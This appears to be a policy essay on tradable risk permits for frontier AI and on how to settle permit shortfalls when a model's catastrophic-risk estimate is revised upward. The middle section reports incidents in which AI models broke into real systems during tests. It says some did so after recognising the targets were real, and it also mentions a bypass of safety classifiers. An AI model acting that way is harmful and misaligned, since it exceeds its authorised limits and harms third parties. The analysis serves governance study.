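# Who surrenders extra permits when a deployed AI model proves riskier than declared

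## Risk permits and what a later upward revision does to them

Under a tradable permit scheme, or cap-and-trade, a regulator decides how much of a harm it will accept in a given period, issues permits that add up to that amount, and requires each firm to surrender permits matching the harm it causes. Firms may buy and sell the permits among themselves. Governments have built such schemes mainly for air pollution; the European Union has run one for carbon dioxide since 2005. Several writers have suggested something similar for frontier AI, the most capable models developed by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the version discussed here, a developer would need permits for the chance that its model causes a catastrophe. As of October 2026, no government runs a market in such permits.

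Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe directly, so someone has to estimate it, and a later estimate may be higher. Suppose a developer surrenders permits for a low estimate and sells the rest. Some months later, new evidence shows that the model was four times as risky as declared. The developer has surrendered too few permits, and another firm has already used the ones it bought. Somebody has to supply the missing permits, or the regulator has to accept more risk than its cap allows.

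### How a permit market works

Most of the terms come from carbon markets. The cap is the total emissions the regulator allows. An allowance is a permit the regulator issues under the cap, usually for one tonne of carbon dioxide. Firms must account for their emissions in each compliance period, often a year, by a fixed deadline.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes how firms get allowances in carbon markets. The regulator can auction them, but the markets in the EU, China, California and South Korea all give out at least some for free, to keep firms from moving somewhere with laxer rules. Under "grandfathering", a firm receives allowances for a shrinking fraction of its past emissions. Under "benchmarking", it receives allowances equal to its output multiplied by a standard rate of emissions per unit, so an efficient steelmaker has spare allowances to sell to a wasteful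 one that received too few. A firm can also bank unused allowances for later years. At the end of the period, each firm surrenders one allowance for every tonne it emitted to the regulator, which cancels them. A firm with too few allowances pays a heavy penalty.

Using a permit costs a firm money even if it got the permit free, because the firm can no longer sell it. Bornstein and Bedi show this in a small model in which a company chooses how much computation $x$ to run. Each unit costs $a$ in electricity and upkeep and requires a permit that trades at price $b$. The parameter $k$ governs how quickly the benefit of extra computation tails off. The company's best choice is $x^* = (k/a)^{1/(k+1)}$ without permits and $x^* = (k/(a+b))^{1/(k+1)}$ with them. If $k = 1$ and the permit price is three times the running cost, the company halves its computation, however many free permits it received,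 because the free allocation does not appear in the second formula. In a market for risk, the same arithmetic gives developers a reason to under-declare, since each unit of risk left out of a declaration frees a permit to sell.

A regulator could tax the harm instead. Scuderi, discussing orbital pollution for the OECD, explains that a tax fixes the price and lets the market settle the quantity, while a permit scheme fixes the maximum quantity and lets the market settle the price. If a model proves riskier than declared, its developer owes back tax under a tax, which it can pay in money, but owes more permits under a cap. If firms have already surrendered every permit for that year, there are none left to buy, and the developer has to find them in another year's supply or in a stock that the regulator kept back.

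### Permits for a probability

A risk permit is a tradable right to create a fixed probability of catastrophe, much as a carbon permit is a right to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide. In the examples here, each permit covers a probability of one in a million per year. A model's declared risk is the estimate used to set how many permits its developer first surrenders. The regulator must also define catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of limits on AI risk, defines it as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but a regulator might well choose a broader definition.

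*Risk Contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already proposed freely tradable budgets for the probability of destroying the world around 2016, explicitly modeled on carbon permits. In its example, an agent starts with a budget of 5 in a trillion and subtracts the risk of every action it takes. An agent that transfers some of its budget must first deduct the chance that the recipient will break the rules. The post has no similar safeguard for when an agent transfers budget that it later turns out to have needed itself.

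One reader raised three objections in the comments that a designer of risk permits has to answer. The easiest to answer is that probabilities can't simply be added. If someone plays Russian roulette seven times with a six-chambered revolver, adding the risks gives seven sixths, which is impossible for a probability. The true chance of dying is $1 - (5/6)^7$, about 72 percent. The error is negligible for small risks but matters for large ones. Gan's formula turns a cumulative hazard $H$ (the instantaneous risk added up over time) into a probability of $1 - e^{-H}$, so 1,000 permits at one in a million each come to 999.5 in a million, half a permit less than the simple sum. But a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, while the probability is about 11.3 percent, a gap of nearly 7,000 permits. The regulator can avoid the problem by defining permits as units of hazard, since hazards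 add exactly.

The same reader pointed out that risk budgets replenish, because a risk that someone ran and survived leaves nothing behind, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide stays in the air after the year ends. The post's author replied that the budget should fall by the best estimate of the risk, whatever happened afterwards. A permit market has to follow the author's rule. If surviving the year cancelled the debt, developers would owe permits only after a catastrophe that left no regulator to collect them.

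The hard part of risk permits is measurement. Unlike carbon dioxide emissions, the probability of destroying the world is difficult to measure, especially to within a few parts in a trillion. The author answered that upper bounds are enough, because a developer can add safeguards until it is confident that the risk lies below some figure, then surrender permits for that figure. This is reasonable as long as the bound holds, but one commenter cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed even though its models showed low risk. A developer that surrenders permits for an upper bound and later learns that the risk exceeds it still has to measure the risk.

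### What people have proposed for AI

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), by Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, comes closest to proposing a risk permit. Christoph is encouraged by the EU's carbon market, which issued too many permits at first and saw the price crash. Regulators then tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47 percent. For AI, he proposes that a regulator decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total computing power ("compute") available for them, and issue permits in units of compute. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier, so a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of compute than one with weak safeguards. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the rules.

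Christoph bases his permits on compute because cloud providers already meter and bill it, whereas rules about a model's capabilities require subjective judgement. But setting the multiplier also requires subjective judgement. If a training run needs 100 permits at a multiplier of 1, and evaluators later decide the multiplier should have been 4, the run needed 400 permits even though the developer reported its compute correctly. Christoph does not say what should happen then. His audits and penalties are meant to make evasion cost more than compliance, so they do little to address an honest evaluation that later evidence overturns. His permits also apply to training, which is over by the time a deployed model turns out to be dangerous, so the developer cannot reduce its obligation by using less compute.

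Bornstein and Bedi would cap the power that companies use for inference, that is, for running finished models for customers, to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Their scheme does not evaluate how dangerous a model is and has no rule for what happens when such an evaluation is overturned. Their allocation method would also work poorly for catastrophic risk. They give each company free allowances in proportion to its computation. A regulator that copied this for risk would give the most permits to the developers creating the most danger, and the total number of permits would vary unless the regulator fixed it separately.

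Others would ration hardware. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their production of robots and compute and auction tradable permits. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes the scenario's figures for 2032, which include a US cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, with robot permits at around 200,000 dollars each. Inspectors can count robots and chips, so a recount might turn up hidden hardware but would not raise the count for hardware already known.

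*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, by contrast limits the risk itself but includes no trading. Its example limit is 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Third-party assessors with the access of an employee would each estimate a company's risk for a coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would determine whether the company complies. The group insists that the assessments look forward, because evaluating a risk afterwards is no use when a single failure is irreversible. It admits that the estimates are subjective, and it notes that a recent risk report by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, contains no quantitative estimates. *CENTRY* (2026) goes further and proposes to re-estimate an AI system's risk continually against a fixed budget. In both designs a higher estimate concerns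 only the company and its overseers, because no company has sold its unused room under the limit to anyone else.

Catastrophe bonds can look similar to risk permits, but they pass the financial loss from a disaster to investors. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, each developer would pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on an independent safety assessment. The bond doesn't give anyone permission to create risk, and no cap limits the total risk.

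### A sound permit and a sound claim

Whether a permit can become invalid after its sale depends on what made it valid. An allowance is valid solely because the regulator issued it. If a power station sells 50 allowances and inspectors later discover that it under-reported its own emissions, the buyer's allowances still cover 50 tonnes. The power station alone owes the regulator more allowances.

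An offset credit, by contrast, is a permit-like unit that a regulator or registry issues for a claimed emissions reduction outside the cap, such as from a forest whose owner promises not to fell it. A factory that buys the credit can emit one extra tonne, which adds nothing to net emissions if the promise really kept a tonne out of the air. If the owner never meant to fell the trees, nothing offsets the factory's tonne. California's regulator can cancel offset credits even after their sale because a credit offsets emissions only if the claim behind it is true.

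A developer's spare risk permits are legally allowances. The regulator issued them under the cap, and a buyer can check that they are genuine. But they were spare only because the developer declared a low risk, based on a forecast about its own model rather than a measurement like the meter reading behind a power station's surplus. When the forecast fails, the buyer has created real risk using permits that the seller needed, much as a factory using a worthless offset credit emits a real tonne against a reduction that never took place. Unlike the worthless credit, though, the seller's mistake adds no units to the system. The number of permits stays where the regulator set it, and the error is in the seller's account of how many it needed. One can reasonably argue from this either that the buyer simply bought a valid permit or that it bought a claim and should have looked into it.

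"Buyer" here means a buyer of permits, normally another developer that needs them for its own model. The people and businesses that pay to use a model are its customers. They do not hold or surrender permits, even if their use of the model contributes to the danger. A firm can be both a buyer and a customer if it buys permits from a rival and also pays to use the rival's model.

### The 300 missing permits

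In the example used throughout, the regulator issues 1,000 permits for the year, which caps the total risk at 1,000 in a million, or 0.1 percent. (These numbers are for convenience. The AI Futures Project's example limit would let a single company create about 120 times that total risk in a year.) Developer A holds 300 permits. It declares a risk of 100 in a million for its model, surrenders 100 permits and sells the other 200 to Developer B, which surrenders them for its own model. The remaining 700 permits cover all other risk in the market.

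Then new evidence raises the official estimate for A's model to 400. This is the revised risk, a later official estimate for the same model and period. A has not trained a new model or found more customers, and B's model has not changed.

| | Permits surrendered | Declared risk | Risk after the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Developer B, using A's permits | 200 | 200 | 200 |
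| All other risk in the market | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,300 |

The year's total risk and surrendered permits balanced at 1,000, but the revision raises the risk to 1,300. The model now requires 400 permits, and only 100 were surrendered for it, so the shortfall is 300. A later surrender that closes this gap is called a true-up. The permits A sold account for only 200 of the shortfall. If A had kept all 300 of its permits, it would still have been 100 short.

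The extra permits can come from A, B or a reserve. Under developer liability, A supplies them because it declared the risk; people who work on carbon markets usually call this seller liability. Under buyer liability, they come from B, which used permits that A could not spare. The reserve is a common stock of permits that the regulator keeps for shortfalls, and if it is used, neither A nor B has to supply them.

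## Deciding whether the risk estimate has really gone up

Before anyone supplies Developer A's 300 missing permits, someone has to establish that its model is riskier than A declared. A higher estimate alone doesn't prove this. Testers may have learned something new about the model, but they may also have changed their method, or the world may have become easier to harm while the model stayed the same.

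A declaration is inaccurate if the true risk was higher all along, and careless if the developer had the means to know that. Accuracy should decide whether there is a permit shortfall, because an honest mistake breaches the cap as badly as a careless one. Carelessness is relevant to penalties and to who should cover the shortfall.

### Five reasons for a higher estimate

| Cause | Was the declaration wrong when made? | Should the rise count? |
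|---|---|---|
| An incident | Often inaccurate; careless if there were warnings | Yes, as far as the incident was unexpected |
| Stronger testing of the same model | Inaccurate, seldom careless | Yes, once others have repeated the result |
| A safeguard that did not work | Inaccurate, often careless | Yes, for as long as it was not working |
| A more dangerous environment | Not necessarily | Yes, from the date of the change |
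| A new estimation method | Not by the method then in force | Only in later compliance periods |

Incidents are the hardest of these to interpret. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. It had noted in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. A third model, used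 only for internal research, stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

Anthropic at first judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's disposition to act as its developers intend. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident involving Mythos 5. At the end of that month, Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The difference matters for permits because a misconfigured test is mostly a problem with the test, whereas a tendency to find reasons to ignore a warning is present in every deployed copy of the model.

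But Anthropic added that it had described both tendencies in earlier documents. If the declared risk already accounts for a known tendency, another incident of it should barely change the estimate.

A regulator also cannot infer the revised risk from the number of incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about 43 in a million. This is the rate at which models without their usual safeguards broke into real systems. It is not a permit count, because none of the break-ins was a catastrophe. The rate is also hard to use. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which models and what period the runs covered, or whether these three incidents were the only ones.

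Stronger testing of an unchanged model is simpler in principle, since the first tests missed a risk that was already there. But the new result has to withstand scrutiny. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government put export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

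Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic attributes the episode to a safety margin in its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. It designed them to block many harmless requests too, so a user can get past them without reaching anything dangerous.

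TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that Anthropic had objected that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad bypass. Anthropic had a product to sell, but if its account is right, the bypass was about as likely whether or not Fable 5 was dangerous, so it was hardly evidence of danger. In that case, a regulator that had demanded extra permits on June 12 would have had to return them. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. If the bypass had been serious, the classifier would have reduced the risk from then on, but Anthropic would still have owed permits for the days before.

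The case for counting a revised risk estimate as a real increase is clearest when a safeguard was never working. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological-weapon classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Around 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nothing alerted the company.

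Anthropic published its February *Risk Report* (2026) during this gap. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), that assessment did not include the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In its next report, in August, Anthropic changed the February rating for this threat from "very low" to "low". This is a revised risk in the strict sense, because it concerns the same models and the same period. The original rating was inaccurate when Anthropic gave it, and arguably careless, since the faulty setting was in the company's own systems.

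Anthropic later searched the conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models, and Anthropic found no clear malicious use. In a permit market, this result could lower the revised risk estimate to the extent that it shows few dangerous people had access, but the absence of a catastrophe alone should not lower the estimate.

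If the risk rises because the environment has become more dangerous, the declaration may still have been correct when it was made. Suppose a cheap new laboratory machine makes it much easier to turn a model's advice into a weapon. The cap limits the danger to the world, so the increase should count, but only from the date the machine appears. *CENTRY* likewise treats risk as dependent on a system's data, hardware and deployment conditions as well as on the model, and the same system can be riskier in one setting than in another.

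The environment can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's August assessment covers both absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the risk the company adds given that other developers exist. Marginal risk would be a poor basis for permits because, if two developers deployed equally dangerous models, each could argue that the other's model would have caused the catastrophe anyway, and neither would surrender any permits.

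A new estimation method can change every estimate even if the models and the world have not changed. In March 2026, METR corrected its estimates of the length of task that AI models can complete (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). Recent models' figures fell by up to 20 percent, although the models were as capable as before. These figures measure ability rather than risk, but a risk estimate based on them would have changed too.

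Now suppose a new method doubles every estimate in the example market. The total rises from 1,000 to 2,000 in a million, and every developer immediately owes more permits, even though the regulator set the cap using the old method. It would be better to introduce the new method at the start of the next compliance period and reconsider the cap at the same time. California takes a similar approach to offset credits, where updating a protocol does not void credits already issued. But an arithmetical mistake in applying the old method to A's model is an ordinary inaccuracy, and A should surrender permits to cover any shortfall it caused.

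The regulator also has to control how risk thresholds are defined, because a developer that could rewrite the definitions could reduce the number of permits it owed. Anthropic changed two of its own risk thresholds between February and August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi worries that the threshold for novel biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts.

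### Turning evidence into permits

Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision. Assessors estimate how likely the new evidence would be if the model were dangerous and how likely it would be if the model were safe. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, $L$. If the declared risk is $r$, the revised risk is

$$r' = \frac{Lr}{Lr + 1 - r}$$

Developer A declared a risk of 100 in a million, so $r = 0.0001$. If the evidence is four times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, the updated risk is $r' = 0.0004/1.0003$, or just under 400 in a million. For small risks the denominator is so close to 1 that multiplying the declared risk by the ratio gives nearly the same result.

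The arithmetic is easy, but the ratio is very uncertain. If the assessors put it at 2, the revised risk is about 200 and A owes 100 more permits. If they put it at 10, the revised risk is about 999 and A owes 899 more. Competent assessors could easily disagree by this much, because there has never been a catastrophe of this kind and so there is no record of how often dangerous models behave in a given way.

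The multiplication also depends on what "dangerous" means. Above, it means that the model will cause a catastrophe within the year. More realistically, assessors might think the model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden flaw, with a yearly risk of 1,000 in a million if it does and practically none if it doesn't. The declared risk is still 100 in a million, but evidence with a ratio of 4 now raises the chance of a flaw to about 31 percent and the risk to 308 in a million.

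| What assessors believed beforehand (declared risk of 100 in every case) | Revised risk, ratio of 2 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% chance of a flaw certain to cause a catastrophe | 200 | 400 | 999 |
| 1% chance of a flaw with a risk of 10,000 in a million | 198 | 388 | 917 |
| 10% chance of a flaw with a risk of 1,000 in a million | 182 | 308 | 526 |
| 50% chance of a flaw with a risk of 200 in a million | 133 | 160 | 182 |

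In the last row, even strong evidence can't double the risk, because the assessors already thought a flaw as likely as not and had already counted most of the danger. A single declared number therefore isn't enough to calculate a revision. Developers should have to declare both the chance that something is wrong with the model and the risk if it is. (The examples keep to the first row, and so to 400.)

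Assessors can also count the same evidence more than once. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real organisation in four runs of a single test. Suppose the model's declared risk was 100 in a million and each run has a ratio of 4. If the runs are independent, the combined ratio is $4^4 = 256$ and the revised risk is about 25,000 in a million, 25 times the whole cap in the example market. The revised risk is only 400 in a million if the runs repeat one weakness in one badly configured test. The right figure is probably much closer to 400, but someone has to judge how independent the runs are.

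*CENTRY* offers a way to automate the updating, using software that watches an AI system from outside and predicts its next interaction. The software then measures how surprising the actual interaction was, infers whether the data, the hardware or the model best explains the surprise, and adjusts its risk ratings.

However, the software infers its ratings without observing the underlying risks. Its guarantee that a system stays within its risk budget holds only if, among other conditions, its estimated probabilities are calibrated, so that events it rates at 1 percent happen about 1 percent of the time. A weather forecaster can check this against thousands of days, but there is no such record for catastrophes. *CENTRY* therefore looks more useful for triggering an investigation than for calculating how many extra permits are owed. It also treats the software's own explanation of an event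 as provisional until later evidence supports it, a precaution worth copying.

### Why estimates for deployed models tend to rise

If an assessor expects the next round of evidence to push a risk estimate up, the estimate should already be higher. The expected change in an honest estimate is therefore zero. Rises may still be much rarer than falls, provided they are larger on average.

Suppose a test sounds an alarm for 40 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the estimate of A's risk from 100 to 400. No alarm has a ratio of two thirds and lowers the estimate to about 67. Nearly all models are safe, so the alarm sounds about one time in ten, and the average estimate after the test is $0.1 \times 400 + 0.9 \times 67$, or about 100, the same as before. So one large upward revision is not a sign of dishonesty. But if a developer's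 estimates rose by much more than they fell over many models, its declarations would look biased.

Such bias can arise even when developers are honest, because they choose which models to deploy partly on the basis of low estimates. Suppose every candidate model has a true risk of 200 in a million, and a test is equally likely to give 100 or 300. The test is right on average. But a developer that tests two candidates and deploys the one with the lower result gets a 100 three times out of four, so it declares 150 on average. With ten candidates, it almost always declares 100. Better testing later raises the estimate to 200, and the developer looks as though it lied.

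The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse. The rule about honest estimates still holds, because a raw test result is not yet an honest estimate. An assessor who knew that comparable models had a risk of about 200 would suspect that a result of 100 was too low. The usual remedy is to move each result towards the average for similar models, and to move it further when the test is noisier.

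The same thing can happen with a single model if its developer keeps adding safeguards, retests after each change, and declares an upper bound at the first low result. Part of the fall in estimated risk may then be real and part luck. The regulator can only correct for this if it knows about the discarded results, so developers should have to register tests before they run them. Without that correction, the regulator should expect risk estimates to rise on average after deployment, even if every developer is honest.

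### From "very low" to a number of permits

No frontier developer is known to publish a numerical probability of catastrophe for a deployed model. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed assessments, but states its conclusions in words. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues described the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the misalignment risk of a new model, Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than before. In June, it again used "very low" for the alignment risk of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model.

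In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic finally raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Most of the ratings in this sequence would not trigger a true-up, because each new one covered new models. Mythos 5 comes closest to an exception, since Anthropic rated it in both June and August, but the August rating also covered a more capable internal model.

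A regulator couldn't convert these words into permits. Suppose "very low" meant anything below 100 in a million and "low" meant 100 to 1,000. The change in August might then mean anywhere from one more permit to nearly a thousand, and the increase in April would stay within "very low". These boundaries are invented, and thezvi sees no strict definition of the levels. Borrowing a scale from elsewhere wouldn't help much. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10 percent, or 100,000 permits.

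The problem gets worse when an assessment combines several verbal judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 relies on a series of claims, including that it is "very unlikely" that severe misalignment exists across many situations without the company knowing. Anthropic splits each risk into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. To get a permit count, one would replace the expected harm with the probability of a catastrophe and multiply the three values. If they are 1 percent, 10 percent and 10 percent, the result is 100 in a million. If each is really twice as high, the result is 800 in a million, but the same words could reasonably describe both sets of numbers.

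Ratings can also rise because the assessor has become less sure. In August, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for automated research did not change, but Anthropic was less confident in it because its best tests had saturated, meaning models now score so well that the tests can't measure further improvement.

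Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to require more permits. Suppose an assessor was sure that a model's risk was 100 in a million. Now she thinks it is probably only 50, but sees a one-in-ten chance that it is 3,550. Her average estimate has risen to 400, so the model needs four times as many permits, even though its most likely risk has halved. The regulator couldn't learn this from a rating of "low" or "very low", so assessors have to report the average and the range of possibilities behind it.

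### Who should make the finding

The developer knows its model best but would have to pay for an upward revision, so it shouldn't make the final decision. An outside auditor is more independent only if its contract allows it to be. Such an auditor can dispute the developer's rating. METR, for example, saw non-public material and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" risk rating for automated research. METR (2026) also published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

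METR had less evidence when it reviewed the August assessment of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This arrangement may be tolerable for voluntary reviews, but a developer that might have to surrender 300 permits because of a finding must not be able to suppress it.

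METR criticized Anthropic for not making its case in the February report, which is different from finding that the risk was higher. A permit scheme needs a rule for this situation. The developer holds most of the evidence, so it should have to support its declaration when challenged. If it can't, the regulator should order a new assessment. When an estimate of 100 is unsupported, the true figure might be 400 or 40, so the regulator can't calculate a permit shortfall until someone produces a better estimate.

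An expert panel is probably the best body to produce the new estimate, with the regulator issuing the formal decision. The regulator must say before the experts vote how it will combine their answers, because afterwards each side will prefer the formula that favours it. If three experts choose ratios of 2, 4 and 10, the median revised risk is 400 and the simple average is 533, a difference of 133 permits.

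The panel should ask whether the best estimate of the risk, given all the evidence, is more likely than not to exceed the declared risk by more than a tolerance band of, say, five percent. Civil courts often use the "more likely than not" standard, but here it should apply to the estimate, not to the catastrophe itself. Nobody could prove that A's model will probably cause a catastrophe, since even the revised risk is only 0.04 percent. A stricter standard would leave more risk without permits, while a looser one would produce more reversals like the one over Fable 5. Punishing a developer for carelessness or deceit should require stronger proof.

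Existing laws would supply some of the evidence. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A scientific panel can alert the EU's AI Office to a suspected risk, and the European Commission can then evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. This is the closest existing arrangement to one in which a panel advises and a regulator decides.

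California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception is sensible for penalties, but if it also excused developers from surrendering permits, total risk could exceed the cap because of an honest error.

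New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses reporting and auditing. Incident reports can start a reassessment, but the EU, California and New York laws do not require developers to state a numerical probability of catastrophe. A permit regulator would have to add that requirement, and would also need the failed tests, discarded results and number of runs behind each reported incident.

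## Calculating how many extra permits are owed

Once a panel has put the risk of Developer A's model at 400 in a million instead of 100, the shortfall is 300 permits. The regulator might still require A to surrender a different number. It might overlook small errors, since two careful estimates of the same risk will always differ a little. It might also count only the time after the error came to light, since no harm has occurred so far. California's carbon market has a detailed rule for small errors.

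### California's five percent rule

The rule is section 95858 of the California Code of Regulations, *Compliance Obligation for Under-Reporting in a Previous Compliance Period*. It applies when a firm has already surrendered its permits for a period and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the market, later finds through an audit or other information that the firm under-reported its emissions.

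If the understatement is less than five percent of the figure the firm first used, the firm doesn't have to do anything. If it is more than five percent, the firm must surrender

$$\text{extra permits} = E - C - 0.05\,C$$

where $C$ is the emissions figure first used and $E$ is the figure CARB has now determined. The last term comes off however large the error is, so the five percent works like the deductible on an insurance policy. (An error of exactly five percent falls under neither clause, but the formula gives zero there anyway.)

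The firm surrenders the extra permits on the next scheduled surrender date, called a compliance event, and penalties for late surrender don't apply before then. CARB's *Preparing for the 2025 Annual Compliance Obligation* (2026) gives the next date as November 2, 2026. A firm that learns of an error in October has a few weeks to find the permits, while one that learns of it in mid-November has almost a year. The firm can use any permits that are valid on the surrender date, including allowances issued for years after the one it misreported. CARB has eight years from the faulty report's verification deadline to find the error.

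California overhauled its carbon market regulation in 2026, with changes effective September 1 (CARB, *California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Market-Based Compliance Mechanisms Regulation*, 2026). The changes did not amend section 95858, so the five percent rule keeps its 2017 wording. CARB's *Amendments to the Regulation for the California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* prints asterisks in place of unchanged sections and does not list section 95858 among the amended ones.

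A German sugar refinery shows how much the deduction can be worth. Its owner, Nordzucker, reported 40,288 tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2005 but left out 2,673 tonnes from drying beet pulp. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG* (2015), a judgment on whether the company also had to pay a fine, Nordzucker corrected its report and surrendered 2,673 more allowances. That is full make-good: one extra permit for every missing one. Under California's formula, it would have surrendered

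$$42{,}961 - 40{,}288 - 2{,}014 \approx 659$$

or about a quarter as many. If it had left out only 2,000 tonnes, it would have surrendered none.

For Developer A, the same formula gives $400 - 100 - 5 = 295$ permits. The five missing permits hardly matter by themselves, but the rule lets every developer understate its risk slightly without owing extra permits. If all the developers in the example market declared about five percent less than they believed, 1,000 permits would cover a risk of 1,050 in a million. A developer caught understating by more would still owe nothing for the first five percent.

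Slight underreporting is less of a problem for carbon, because fuel bills and meters make it hard to take a few percent off a report without lying, which regulators can punish separately. But a risk estimate depends on dozens of debatable assumptions. A developer could choose whichever assumption gives the lower risk each time and end up with an estimate that is five percent too low, even though each choice is defensible.

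### Five percent of what

A band of five percent would also do little to prevent disputes over honest differences, because estimates of AI risk can differ severalfold. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected AI models' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, which agreed with one another more than human experts do. The average was 10.2 percent, but the middle 90 percent of the models ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, so the top of the range was four and a half times the bottom. Newer models agreed more closely, although that may only mean that their developers trained them on similar text. The question was much broader than the yearly risk of one deployed model. Estimates for a single model could be closer together, but they are unlikely to be within five percent of each other.

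Published human estimates are further apart. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of how much computing power to spend on safety, uses 75 percent as its main probability of catastrophe and 25 percent as an alternative, both taken from forecasters. If the regulator counts permits in units of hazard, these become 1.39 and 0.29, so the higher estimate is nearly five times the lower one, rather than three times. Part of the gap exists because the forecasters answered different questions. One estimate was for a period of very rapid AI progress with hardly any safety work, and the other was for an AI takeover by 2100.

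The regulator could replace the five percent with a ratio, and reopen a declaration only if the revised risk is at least, say, one and a half times the declared risk. Some errors change the estimated levels of risk but not the ratios between them. When *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* changed its starting probability, its estimated levels of risk moved a lot, but results that depended on ratios between hazards stayed the same. Likewise, if the official method makes every model look three times as dangerous as it is, A's estimate rises from 300 to 1,200 instead of from 100 to 400, but it still quadruples. The error therefore wouldn't affect whether the regulator reopens A's declaration, though A would owe 900 permits instead of 300.

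A wide band lets developers understate their risk by much more without owing extra permits. With a band of one and a half, developers could create a risk of 1,500 in a million with 1,000 permits. To keep the real risk at 1,000 in a million, the regulator would have to assume everyone will do this and issue only 667 permits, which would punish developers that declare honestly.

The regulator should phase in the charge rather than copy California's deductible. Between a revised risk of 150 and 200, A could owe two permits for every point above 150, which would bring it to the full shortfall of 100 permits at 200. Above 200, it would owe one more permit per point, reaching 300 at 400. A deductible that subtracted half of the declared risk from every bill would reduce those 300 permits to 250. If the regulator instead charged the full shortfall as soon as A left the band, A would owe nothing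 at 149 and 51 permits at 151, and both sides would spend a lot of money arguing over those two points.

### Making developers pay for their own margin

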